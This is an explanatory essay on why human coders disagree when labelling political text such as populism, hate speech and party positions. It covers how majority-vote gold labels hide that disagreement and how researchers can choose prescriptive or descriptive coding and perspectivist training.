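# Label disagreement among human coders, and how to train and evaluate language models on contested political concepts

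## What label disagreement is and why majority labels hide it

Label disagreement occurs when people who classify the same text give it different labels. It is common when the categories are political. Readers differ over whether a speech is populist, a post is hateful, a news report is biased or a comment opposes immigration. Researchers collect labels to train and test computer programs, which can then classify far more text than people could read. When readers disagree, researchers usually keep the label that most of them chose and drop the rest.

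### From a concept to a score

A typical project starts with a concept, such as populism, and a question, such as which parties in a parliament use populist language most. The researchers write a codebook of definitions and rules for applying the concept. They divide their material into items, which are texts or pieces of text, and give every item to several coders, the people who assign the labels ("annotators" in much of the technical literature). If the coders disagree, the majority's answer becomes the gold label, the single label that the researchers treat as correct. The researchers then use the gold labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. They test it on items kept out of training and count how often its answers match the gold labels. If the score is good enough, they run the classifier on the whole collection and draw conclusions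 from the totals.

Erhard, Hanke and colleagues (2023) took this route, but without the majority vote, in *PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag*, which used speeches from the German federal parliament. Their codebook divided populism into anti-elitism, an attack on a corrupt elite, and people-centrism, an appeal to a virtuous people. Coders could mark either one only if the sentence also moralised. Five political science students, trained before and during the work, labelled 8,795 sentences over five and a half months and still differed a great deal. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.41 for anti-elitism and 0.24 for people-centrism. At least one coder found people-centrism in 1,608 sentences, but the published percentages imply that all five found it in at most about a dozen.

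In discussions with the team, all the coders gave reasonable justifications for their choices, and much of the disagreement came from the moralising condition. The team therefore did not use a majority vote. It counted a sentence as anti-elitist or people-centric if at least one coder had marked it so, and it published coder-level data, which record every coder's label for every item along with an identifier for the coder.

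*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that most reduce several coders' answers to one label. Dataset creators used a simple majority in 48 cases, brought in further coders in 27, held meetings to settle differences in eight, and in nine discarded the items on which coders disagreed.

Researchers give each item a single label more out of habit than technical need. Training measures how far a classifier's prediction is from the correct label, and the standard formula takes one correct label per item. But Sirotkina (2026) points out in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* that replacing that label with the share of coders who chose each answer takes a one-line change in existing software. She traces the single-label practice to annotation platforms whose designers expected one label per item.

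There is still a good argument for majority voting when a question has a right answer. If each of five coders is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that voting assumes that a true label exists and is worth finding, and that consensus among coders points to it. Both assumptions are reasonable when coders are deciding whether a sentence mentions a tax, but it is doubtful that a single true label exists when they are deciding whether the sentence is populist.

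### What makes a political concept contested

The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasted two disputes about a picture. In the first, one person says it is painted in oils and another says tempera. They agree on what the words mean, so examining the paint would settle the matter. In the second, they dispute whether the picture is a work of art. They may agree on every fact about it and still differ, because they disagree about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie called a concept essentially contested if using it properly "inevitably involves endless disputes". He thought no argument could end such disputes, but he did not consider them empty, since respectable arguments and evidence sustain them.

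He set five conditions for a concept of this kind: it expresses a value judgement; the thing it values has several parts; people can rank those parts differently; new circumstances can change what counts, in ways that nobody can set in advance; and each side knows that others dispute its use and defends its own against theirs. Democracy was one of his examples. People can correctly use the word to mean chiefly the power of citizens to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, or continuous participation in public life.

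Gallie recognized the objection that people who seem to dispute one concept may simply be using one word for two. He answered with an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, that has no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call their own team "the champions". They are contesting the same title because every team took its way of playing from a common model, whose qualities they weigh differently. He therefore added two conditions that separate a contested concept from a confused one. Its users must all acknowledge an original exemplar, and it must be plausible that their rivalry maintains or improves what the exemplar achieved.

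Populism meets these conditions only in part. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser, in *Populism*, state that it "truly is an essentially contested concept", and it does have parts that people can rank differently. Scholars have described it as an ideology, a political strategy, a style of behaviour and an irresponsible economic policy, while some historians of the United States regard it as a healthy mobilisation of ordinary people. But Gallie had words of praise in mind, whereas "populist" is mostly used as a reproach, and politicians seldom apply it to themselves. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser also note that populism has no defining text or prototypical case, so it lacks the common exemplar. By Gallie's test, some disputes about populism may therefore be confusions that a clear definition would remove.

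For labelling text, a looser definition is enough. A concept is contested if competent people dispute its proper use, often along political lines. Researchers can give all coders one definition (prescriptive coding) or ask coders for their own judgement (descriptive coding). Under either approach, coders will agree on many items, since people who dispute where populism begins can still agree that a remark about the parliamentary timetable is not populist.

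### Slips, misread rules, ambiguous texts and differences of judgement

A contested concept is only one reason why two labels may differ. In June 2015 the Green politician Friedrich Ostendorff told the German government that society, taxpayers and farmers were paying for its inaction. Erhard and colleagues present the sentence as both anti-elitist and people-centric. A coder who answers no to people-centrism may have meant to click yes. She may have misread the rule and think that the speaker has to use the word "people". The text may be ambiguous, because out of context a reader cannot tell whether the farmers stand for ordinary citizens or for an interest group. Or she may have understood both the sentence and the rule, and judged that complaining about costs is not moralising.

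Slips and misread rules are errors, and a coder would normally withdraw the label once someone pointed the error out. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes random disagreement to passing causes such as inattention and fatigue, and separates all errors from labels that differ but are still valid. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a coder who seems to have misread a rule may have lacked one that nobody wrote down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook for credit-claiming, in which politicians present benefits as their own doing. Coders who had several rounds of training while the researchers refined the codebook reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Independent coders using the released codebook reached about 0.43. Less practice may explain part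 of the gap, but the trained coders may also have shared conventions that were missing from the written rules.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicates the coding in 14 political science papers and finds that clarifying an underspecified codebook reduces disagreement among human coders, though some ambiguity may remain.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for the differences that remain after errors are excluded, where all the labels are plausible. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views involved cannot all hold. Coders can choose different labels without contradicting each other when a sentence has two natural readings or fits two categories. "Disagreement" is still the ordinary word for any difference between labels, whatever the reason. Valid disagreement is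 the part that recurs whenever people code the same text, because the text supports more than one reading. Perspectivism is the view that such differing judgements belong in the data and, in its strong form, also in the model's output.

The share of disagreement that is error varies by task. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated answers from language models. Coders disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like pure error. The material is not political, and the labels alone could not have shown how much of the disagreement was error. This is because, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) shows, the same difference between two people counts as noise if one assumes a single truth for each item, and as information if one assumes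 that each person's judgement can be true for that person.

### Two votes of six to four

An invented example shows what a majority vote removes. Ten coders, five left-leaning and five right-leaning, read four sentences and say whether each is populist.

| Sentence | Left-leaning coders saying yes | Right-leaning coders saying yes | All coders saying yes | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 | populist |
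| B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 | populist |
| C | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | populist |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | not populist |

The coders split along political lines on sentence A. They split just as evenly overall on sentence B, but that split is unrelated to their politics. Sentences A, B and C all have the same gold label, even though the coders all agreed on C.

Keeping the vote totals recovers only part of this information. An item's label distribution, called a soft label when it is used to train models, is the share of coders who chose each label. It separates C (100 per cent yes) from A and B, but A and B both come out at 60 per cent yes and 40 per cent no. With camps of equal size, the overall share is the average of the two camps' shares, p = (p_left + p_right) / 2, and many pairs of shares have the same average. Six yes votes can split 5–1, 4–2, 3–3, 2–4 or 1–5 between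 left and right. To tell these splits apart, a researcher needs to know each coder's label and camp. Such records are rare. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 came with no information about the coders' backgrounds, and only three reported political leanings.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, simulated a case similar to sentence A, in which women and men rate a misogynistic comment for toxicity. Their measure runs from 0, when opinions cluster around one point, to 1, when they form sharply separate peaks. The ratings scored 0.62 for all coders together, 0.10 for women alone and 0.37 for men alone. Ratings on a scale still show two peaks when the groups are pooled, but yes-or-no votes are reduced to one number, which is the same for sentences A and B.

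The gold label for sentence A also depends more on the choice of coders than the label for B does. If other coders from each camp voted in the same proportions, a pool of three left-leaning and seven right-leaning coders would give A 4.4 yes votes on average, and most often the label "not populist", while B would still average six. Sirotkina makes the general point that when judgements follow social position, a single label favours the largest group in the pool.

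In real data, weak majorities tend to fall on the labels that researchers care about. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop? (2026)* reports a pilot in which crowd workers labelled 200 TikTok items as anti-immigrant or not. They were unanimous on 63 per cent of the items that ended up as "not anti-immigrant", but on only 30 per cent of the "anti-immigrant" ones. The majority labels were still far from arbitrary, since an expert who later relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers agreed with the majority on 88 per cent of them. Of the expert's 14 disagreements, 11 were on items that had already split the crowd, and the gold labels don't show which items those were.

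*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up (2026)* argues that if 40 per cent of Arabic speakers find a statement offensive and 60 per cent do not, that split is a fact about hate speech in their communities, and that the gold label "not hate speech" discards it.

Losing the disagreement affects what a model learns, what its score means and what researchers conclude about politics. A classifier trained on gold labels receives sentences A, B and C as equally good examples of populism. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies these effects in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset in which 42.6 per cent of the disagreement is over whether a post is "hateful" or "offensive". When a model trained on the majority labels made errors on that boundary, its average confidence was 0.71. Training that took account of the coders' differences lowered this confidence to about 0.5 but did not make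 the model more accurate on those cases.

A classifier that reproduces all four gold labels in the example is 100 per cent accurate, but it matches 90 per cent of the left-leaning coders' individual votes and 70 per cent of the right-leaning coders'. If the four sentences came from one party's speeches, a majority of the left-leaning coders would label three of them populist, and a majority of the right-leaning coders would label two. A party whose speakers favour sentences like A could therefore rise or fall in a ranking of populist parties depending on which coders were chosen, and nobody who had only the gold labels could detect this.

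## Deciding what the label is supposed to mean

Whether a majority vote loses anything important depends on what the researchers want a label to record. A label can record whether a sentence meets their own definition of "populist", how a public (such as the adults of one country) judges the sentence, or how a particular group (such as the people a speaker attacks) judges it. Four of the ten coders said sentence A was not populist. If the sentence meets the researchers' definition, those four were wrong. If the ten coders stand for a public, the four are a minority of 40 per cent, and their answers belong in the result. If the researchers want to know how right-leaning voters hear the sentence, only five of the votes matter, and four of those are no.

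### Two definitions of populism

In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) divide the path from an idea to a number into four levels. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people associate with a word. The systematised concept is the specific version a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are procedures for scoring cases, which in text coding means the questions and rules in the codebook. Scores are the results. Researchers work downwards by choosing a definition, turning it into questions and scoring the cases. They also work upwards when unexpected scores lead them to change a question or amend the definition.

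Two teams studying populism can start from the same background concept and define it differently. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser treat populism as a set of ideas in which a pure people faces a corrupt elite and politics should follow the people's general will. A team that adopts this definition might ask coders whether a sentence sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Other scholars treat populism as a style. A team that follows them might ask whether the speaker uses blunt, everyday language and ignores the manners expected of politicians. Suppose the four sentences in the invented example read as follows, and the ten coders voted without a definition.

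| Sentence | A set of ideas | A style of speech | Coders saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A self-serving judiciary has again set aside what honest citizens voted for." | populist | not populist | 6 of 10 |
| B: "Spare us the speech, minister, and come and fill my van at these prices." | not populist | populist | 6 of 10 |
| C: "Those crooks never did a day's work. Let decent folk run this country." | populist | populist | 10 of 10 |
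| D: "The committee will resume its work on Thursday." | not populist | not populist | 0 of 10 |

Both teams would code two of the four sentences as populist and give the party the same score, although they disagree about half of the sentences. If a party used only sentences like A, one team would score it 100 per cent and the other zero.

Adcock and Collier separate disputes about measurement from disputes about concepts. Their example is a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy in Mexico before 2000, when the long-dominant party handed over power. Someone who rejects the score may think that the indicator fails to capture the study's definition of democracy, or that the definition is a poor one. Adcock and Collier count only the first objection as a measurement problem. For sentence A, a critic who says that the codebook's "elite" does not include judges is questioning the measurement. A critic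 who says that nobody so polite can be a populist is rejecting the definition, and recoding the sentence will not resolve that objection.

Existing meanings still limit how researchers can plausibly define a contested concept, and a researcher who strays outside them risks being misunderstood. Within those limits, Adcock and Collier advise researchers to justify their choice by the purpose of the study and to avoid claims about what the concept "really" means. For example, scholars who study how democracy affects socioeconomic equality have to leave equality out of their definition of democracy. By the same reasoning, a team that wants to know whether populist ideas lead politicians to speak crudely cannot include crude speech in its definition of populism, because it would then find the connection whatever the speeches contained.

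A one-sentence definition is also not enough. Researchers need to set out the parts of the concept and how it differs from similar concepts, and they often discover what is missing only when they score cases. Scholars of Central and South America noticed that some elected governments had little authority over the military but still met the procedural definition of democracy, so they added the condition that an elected government must have effective power to rule. Adcock and Collier call this a "friendly amendment" because it improves a definition without replacing it. Moralising caused much of the disagreement in Erhard and colleagues' Bundestag project, and a fuller account of it would also be a friendly amendment.

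The four levels also fit a study of public judgement. In such a study, the systematised concept is "what adults in this country call populist", the indicator is a question put to a sample of them, and the score is the share who say yes. The researchers should not give the coders a definition, because they would then be measuring how well the coders follow it.

### Agreement as a condition of inference

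Content analysis is the coding of texts by explicit rules, and researchers who use it usually want labels that follow their own definition. Klaus Krippendorff gave the standard argument for requiring coders to agree. In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, he distinguishes three properties of coded data. Labels are stable if the same coder gives them again on another occasion, replicable if other coders give them independently, and accurate if they match a trusted standard. Accuracy would be the best evidence, but trusted standards are rare, and where one exists, little coding remains to be done. He therefore settles on replicability.

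If other coders cannot reproduce the labels, nobody can tell whether a difference between two parties comes from their speeches or from the people who coded them. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) summarises the conventional view that without agreement, researchers can draw no valid inference from the data. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because coders can agree on labels that fail to measure the concept.

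Baden and colleagues dispute that every text has one correct label, because valid disagreement reflects the text itself. Researchers who find low agreement usually tighten the instructions until the coders agree, which risks "buying reliability at the cost of validity". A team could get perfect agreement on the four invented sentences by counting a sentence as populist only if it contains both "the people" and "the elite". None of the four does, so every coder would label them all as not populist, and the party would score zero.

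Defenders of strict codebooks can answer that readers can inspect such a rule, see that the team counted explicit phrases, and refuse to conclude that the party is not populist. But this defence works only if the team also renames what it measured, because a team that narrows its rule and keeps the word "populism" has replaced its systematised concept without saying so.

Researchers can demand replication and still allow more than one reading of a text. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* presents a tool for assessing the reliability of multiple interpretations, and Baden and colleagues count disagreement as valid only if it is replicable. Both sides therefore expect new coders to reproduce a result. They differ over whether coders must give a sentence the same label every time or may split over it in the same way each time.

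### Prescriptive and descriptive coding

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) that researchers should decide, before collecting labels, whether the labels should apply one belief or record many. In prescriptive coding, the guidelines set one belief about what counts as hateful, for example, and coders apply it whether or not they share it. A social media company that needs a classifier to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive labels. In descriptive coding, coders give their own views, and the dataset works like a very detailed survey. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they criticize projects that don't choose between them and end up with labels that neither represent a range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

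They tested the contrast by randomly splitting 60 coders into three groups of 20 and having them label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.20 for personal judgement, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

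The short definition did not increase agreement among coders, and the posts that divided the control group did not differ systematically from those that divided the personal-judgement group. A project that gives coders a one-paragraph definition and settles labels by majority vote may therefore be collecting opinions when the researchers believe they are applying a standard. The experiment shows that people can follow detailed guidelines, but not that these guidelines captured hate speech well. Guidelines based on a different definition might have produced just as much agreement on different labels.

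Prescriptive guidelines cannot cover every case, so coders fall back on their own judgement in the gaps. Someone also has to choose the belief that the guidelines express, though people outside the project can read that belief and contest it. Descriptive coding needs far more people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of beliefs takes dozens, if not hundreds, of coders for each item. One study they mention collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. The quality of descriptive labels is also hard to check, because an unusual label may be a careless mistake or a considered opinion.

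The wording of the question can change the answers even when the definition stays the same. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than that it matched the description. Since "populist" is mostly a reproach, coders might likewise hesitate to apply the word to a sentence even when they would readily confirm that it has the relevant features. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a prescriptive codebook to ask coders only about the features, then applying the word themselves.

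### Keeping one label or all of them

Prescriptive and descriptive coding give coders different tasks, while the two versions of perspectivism differ in what researchers do with the labels afterwards. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call an approach weakly perspectivist if researchers gather many people's judgements but still settle on one label for each item, which they may do by a weighted vote or in a meeting where everyone can give their view. In strong perspectivism, researchers keep all the labels when they train and test the model. The simplest method is to copy each item into the training data once for every label it received, so sentence A would appear six times as populist and four times as not populist.

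Cabitza and colleagues object to the single label because it may represent hardly anyone. In an emotion recognition study they cite, raters on average agreed with the majority less than half the time. In another, 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89 per cent of them. The medical figure is weak evidence for their view, because an expert who disagrees with the majority on one image in nine may be wrong about that image.

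Cabitza and colleagues concede that perspectivism requires more raters, fits poorly with standard methods and makes validation harder, because there is no agreed truth to test against. They also list as unsolved the problem of when and how subjective judgement can be separated from error. This problem is serious for anyone who keeps every label, because a model trained on all of them also learns from coders' lapses. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite research covering four language tasks in which coders answered inconsistently about 25 per cent of the time.

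Sirotkina recommends the weak version for factual coding, such as detecting events or the status of a bill, and the strong version for evaluative coding, such as tone or toxicity. She warns that keeping every label in a factual task may present noise as perspective. Coding populism can be either kind of task. Whether sentence A sets honest citizens against a self-serving elite is close to a factual question once a codebook has explained the terms, but a coder who is asked without a codebook whether the sentence is populist has to make an evaluative judgment.

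### Whose judgement counts

Fleisig and colleagues describe perspectivism as a paradigm shift in which researchers treat disagreement as information instead of blaming it on confusing tasks or poor coders. They support the shift and trace part of the older attitude to a confusion between two meanings of "bias". A coder whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but she isn't necessarily prejudiced. She may belong to the community that a post is about and understand it better than the other coders, in which case the average may reflect their prejudice.

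But the minority view can also be the prejudiced one, and so can the view of a whole group. Röttger and colleagues report findings that non-Black coders are more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic. Keeping every label preserves this pattern. A perspectivist can reply that recording a judgement does not endorse it, and that keeping labels with the coders' backgrounds lets people detect a prejudice that a majority vote would have made the official answer. That is a good reply for a study of how people judge language, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether to remove a post, because a record of who finds the post toxic does not settle whose judgement to follow.

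Fleisig and colleagues find that perspectivist research often leaves this question unanswered. They recommend that researchers state in advance which differences they will accept. Coders may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". For hate speech, the limits are much harder to draw. Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each person's view. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of approaches from "democratic" to "expert-driven". The democratic approach counts everyone equally, which suits setting a community's norms. The expert-driven approach counts only informed people, and experience of being a target can be a form of expertise. A majority vote counts all coders equally, so a team that uses it by default has taken a position without arguing for it. In later work, Xu and Jurgens conclude that most fairness evaluations in this field are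 still descriptive rather than normative.

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, rejects the approach on other grounds, arguing that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. A coder who honestly reports that a sentence offends her tells us something about herself, but it takes a further argument to show that the sentence is offensive. He also objects that perspectivism makes discrimination measurable without fighting it, and that it leaves coders' working conditions unchanged. Labelling is repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and some of the variation that perspectivists value may come from coders being tired or hungry.

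Anyone who uses coders' feelings to show what a text contains is confusing sincerity with truth. That objection does not apply to a study of how voters receive a speech, because there the researchers need sincere answers. Researchers can test the point about fatigue by having rested coders label the same texts, which should reduce any disagreement that comes from tiredness.

Valette would replace much of the labelling of short fragments with slower analysis of whole texts in context, and with information the texts already carry, such as a review's rating. For hate speech, he suggests collecting all the posts of a known habitual hater, so that coders don't have to pick out hateful posts one by one. But doing the same in politics would mean labelling every speech by a supposedly populist party as populist, which assumes what the research is meant to find out.

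### Matching the label to the research question

Before writing a codebook or recruiting coders, researchers can decide what a label means by completing the sentence "this label is correct if ...". From their answer, they can work out who should code, what instructions the coders need and what a disagreement means.

| Research question | The label is correct if ... | Coders and instructions | Treatment of disagreement |
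|---|---|---|---|
| Which parties in a parliament express populist ideas most often? | the sentence meets the codebook's definition | trained coders who apply one detailed set of rules | look for an error or a gap in the rules, then settle on one label; report texts that still support two readings |
| Do voters consider a broadcaster's election reports biased? | it is what a voter honestly thinks | a representative sample of voters, with no definition of bias | report the share who say yes, overall and by party supported |
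| Do immigrants find posts about immigration hateful? | it is what an immigrant honestly thinks | immigrants from the communities that the posts discuss | report the split among them, and do not let other people's labels outvote theirs |

Some projects need more than one kind of label. A platform might survey immigrants and the wider public before it writes its rules on hateful posts, and then have trained coders apply those rules. It should store the two sets of labels separately, because a label that conflicts with the rules is an error if it comes from a coder but not if it comes from a survey respondent.

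The wording of conclusions needs the same care. A survey can show that voters regard a party's speeches as populist, but showing that the speeches express populist ideas requires a different method, such as a codebook study. That study can't show that any voter notices those ideas.

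## Why coders disagree about political text

The ten coders in the invented example split six to four over two of the four sentences, and the totals don't show why. The cause may lie in the text, the coding scheme or the coders. Researchers need to know which it is to decide whether to show coders more of the speech, rewrite a rule, or recruit different people.

Baden and colleagues distinguish valid disagreement, which arises from the text regardless of who codes it, from coder bias, which a coder brings to every text. They attribute valid disagreement to ambiguity, polysemy and interchangeability. Many of their examples come from a project on election forecasts, in which coders recorded whom a forecast was about, whether it predicted a win or a defeat, and how probable that outcome was.

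### Too little information, or too much

A text is ambiguous when it contains too little information to settle the label. People leave out what their audience already knows or does not need, but coders may need that information to choose a label. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, the columnist Thomas Friedman tweeted "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?" The first half is a confident forecast, but the question at the end makes it less certain. A coder can record either a predicted win for Trump or a real chance of his defeat, because the tweet rules out neither.

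Some ambiguity is deliberate. A vague promise lets each audience hear what it prefers, and a hint lets someone voice a disreputable idea without answering for it. In a project on conspiracy theories in readers' comments, only a tiny fraction of posts referred to one unambiguously. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a reader of the Israeli news site Walla! asked whether it wasn't strange that doctors and nurses had not yet caught the virus and died. The comment refers to a conspiracy theory only if its writer had a secret plot in mind. Coders who accept only explicit statements would miss most comments like this one, but if they accepted every possible hint, they would find conspiracy theories almost everywhere.

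Sentence B in the invented example, "Spare us the speech, minister, and come and fill my van at these prices," may be ambiguous too. If "us" means ordinary people, the speaker is appealing to the people against a politician. If it means the others in the room, he is only impatient. Left-leaning and right-leaning coders have the same reasons to hesitate, which would explain why both groups split three to two.

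Coders may also disagree because of polysemy, where a text carries several meanings at once. In one TikTok video, Palestinian protesters held up a sign that read "We cannot breathe since 1948". The sign combines the last words of George Floyd, the Black American whom Minnesota police murdered in 2020, with the year of Israel's independence. Coders can easily label the video as critical of Israel, but they may disagree about whether it also criticises the United States or denies Israel's right to exist. Coders who choose different labels may each be right. Letting them choose several labels helps, but separate labels don't capture the sign's main point, which is the comparison between the two struggles.

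More context often resolves an ambiguity. Friedman's next tweet, for example, might have shown what he expected. Context helps less with polysemy, as in the protesters' case, because they meant both things.

### Two codes for one meaning

Codes are interchangeable when the meaning of a text is clear but the scheme offers more than one correct way to record it. In 2020 the Democratic politician Stacey Abrams tweeted that Trump knew that "if there is full participation, he will likely not win". Her forecast was clear, but the coding scheme had separate entries for outcome and probability, so one coder could record a Trump defeat as likely and another a Trump win as unlikely. They would then disagree on both entries despite understanding the tweet in the same way.

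Senator Bernie Sanders said he did not believe that "we will defeat Donald Trump with a candidate like Joe Biden". A coder could record this comment as an unlikely win for Biden, an unlikely defeat for Trump, a likely win for Trump or a likely defeat for Biden.

Baden and colleagues added formal rules for such cases. If a forecast involved one candidate's win and the other's defeat, coders recorded only the win. If "not" could apply to either the outcome or the probability, they attached it to the probability. These rules make coders agree, but two forecasts with the same meaning can now receive different codes because their phrasing differs slightly. Each added rule also gives tired coders another chance to make a mistake. Since the disagreement comes from the coding scheme, researchers can sometimes remove it after coding instead. In a race between two candidates, they could convert "likely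 defeat" and "unlikely win" to the same value before comparing coders.

All three problems can occur in a single sentence, such as the economist Paul Krugman's prediction that "it will be almost impossible for Trump to win reelection legitimately". Baden and colleagues count at least five valid combinations of outcome and probability for this sentence. Without the word "legitimately", coders would only have to choose between two interchangeable codes.

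| How the coder understands "legitimately" | Recorded as a win for Trump | Recorded as a defeat for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| It excludes objectionable but legal methods, so he could still win lawfully by using them | remotely possible | very possible |
| It excludes illegal methods, and a victory gained by them would not be a win | very unlikely | very likely |
| It also raises a second scenario, in which he wins illegitimately | possible | no separate code |

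The first two rows differ because of ambiguity, since Krugman did not specify the methods. The third row adds polysemy, because the sentence describes both a fair defeat and an unfair victory. The two columns are interchangeable ways of recording the same forecast.

Baden and colleagues add that a reader's politics may influence the choice between the rows, since left-leaning American media portrayed Trump as quite capable of fraud. Because the text is open to interpretation, a coder who shares that view may think of illegal methods first, which can affect the label she chooses.

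These examples show that one text can have several correct codes, but not how much of the disagreement in an ordinary project comes from such texts. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, measured part of the text's contribution to disagreement. They used three datasets of tweets, Reddit posts and arguments that coders had labeled for moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty, or for human values. For each text, they calculated a disagreement score that is 0 if coders make the same choices and rises to 1 if they split evenly on every label. They then tried to predict the score from features that a computer can measure, such as length, readability, emotional tone and irony.

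The features explained 18 per cent of the variation in disagreement for the tweets, 10 per cent for the Reddit posts and 3 per cent for the arguments. Complexity explained the most in all three datasets, and coders disagreed more about more complex texts. In the tweets and Reddit posts, they also disagreed more when the text was ironic. Falk and Lapesa suggest that there was less to explain in the arguments because they were better written and their coders had stricter guidelines.

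These percentages probably understate how much the text contributes to disagreement, since measures of sentence length or tone cannot show that "legitimately" has two readings. The datasets also lacked information about the coders, so Falk and Lapesa could not compare the influence of the text with that of the coders' politics.

### What a party's name adds

Coders often know who is speaking, and this may affect how they interpret the words. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the original party names and randomly assigned each statement to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP), the radical-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) or no party. A coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective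 immigration policy", or the same sentence beginning "We Greens". Ten coders labelled every statement as positive towards immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear. Because the party names were assigned at random, any systematic differences in how coders labelled statements from different parties must come from the names.

The Greens' name made a positive label 22 percentage points more likely than no name did, mostly at the expense of the neutral label. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, re-estimated the results before running the same test on language models, which also reacted to party names. Their model estimates how far each name multiplies the odds of a more favourable label. From its coefficients, the factor is about 3.3 for the Greens and 0.4 for the Freedom Party. For the Social Democrats it is 1.0 and for the People's Party 0.9, neither of which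 differs reliably from no effect. (The abstract of the original article has the Freedom Party's name making an anti-immigration label less likely, but the coefficients in the article's own appendix point the other way.)

Whether these shifts are errors depends on what the label should record. One statement in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's appendix is a promise of "a clear line" on foreigners and asylum. Coming from the Freedom Party, this very likely means fewer immigrants, so a coder labeling the party's intent is right to use the party's name. If the codebook limits the label to what is stated in the sentence, the name should make no difference.

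A party name can also change labels without causing disagreement. If all ten coders hold the same belief about the Freedom Party, its name will shift their labels in the same direction, and their agreement score may rise. A researcher could then conclude that the party's statements are more hostile to immigration than identical statements by its rivals. The name causes disagreement only if some coders recognise the party and others do not, or if they believe different things about it. The experiment did not compare coders with different politics, so it is better evidence for the influence of shared knowledge than for that of partisanship.

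Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders turn to the party name when a statement is ambiguous. This is plausible, but the models in their appendix give it little support, because none of the estimates of an extra effect of party names on ambiguous statements differs reliably from zero. With only ten coders and 200 statements, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

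### Vague sentences and distant parties

A much larger experiment, *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025), recruited about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and about 2,000 in the United States. The researchers preregistered the Dutch study and later repeated it in the United States without a separate registration. Participants read sentences on four issues and said whether the party was in favour, against, or took no stance. The researchers randomly varied both whether participants saw the party's name or just "X" and whether the sentence stated a position or was vague.

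| Issue | Position stated | Position not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration (US) | Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult | Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders |
| Taxes (Netherlands) | Labour says the top earners' tax rate should go up | Labour says the tax system must be changed |

Van der Velden and colleagues call the sentences in the last column underspecified, because a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the party's position. Under their strict scoring rule, "no stance" was the only correct answer to these sentences. Under the lenient rule, which they added after registering their plan, an inferred direction also counted as correct, except for the sentence about immigration.

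The researchers expected people to make more mistakes about parties far from their own views. They measured this distance as the gap between a participant's position and the party's on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. Distance made almost no difference. In the Netherlands under the strict rule, each extra point of distance raised the estimated chance of a correct answer by 0.2 percentage points, or by two points across the whole scale. Other measures, such as whether the participant had voted for the party, showed no sign of ideological bias either.

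The results were less consistent for underspecified sentences. In the Netherlands, under the strict rule, participants furthest from the party were correct about ten percentage points more often than those closest to it. In the United States, under the lenient rule, they were correct about five points less often. The article calls this evidence mixed, and its results and conclusion differ on which country supports the original hypothesis. The findings on political knowledge also varied with the country and the scoring rule. These interactions are weak evidence that underspecified sentences bring out partisanship.

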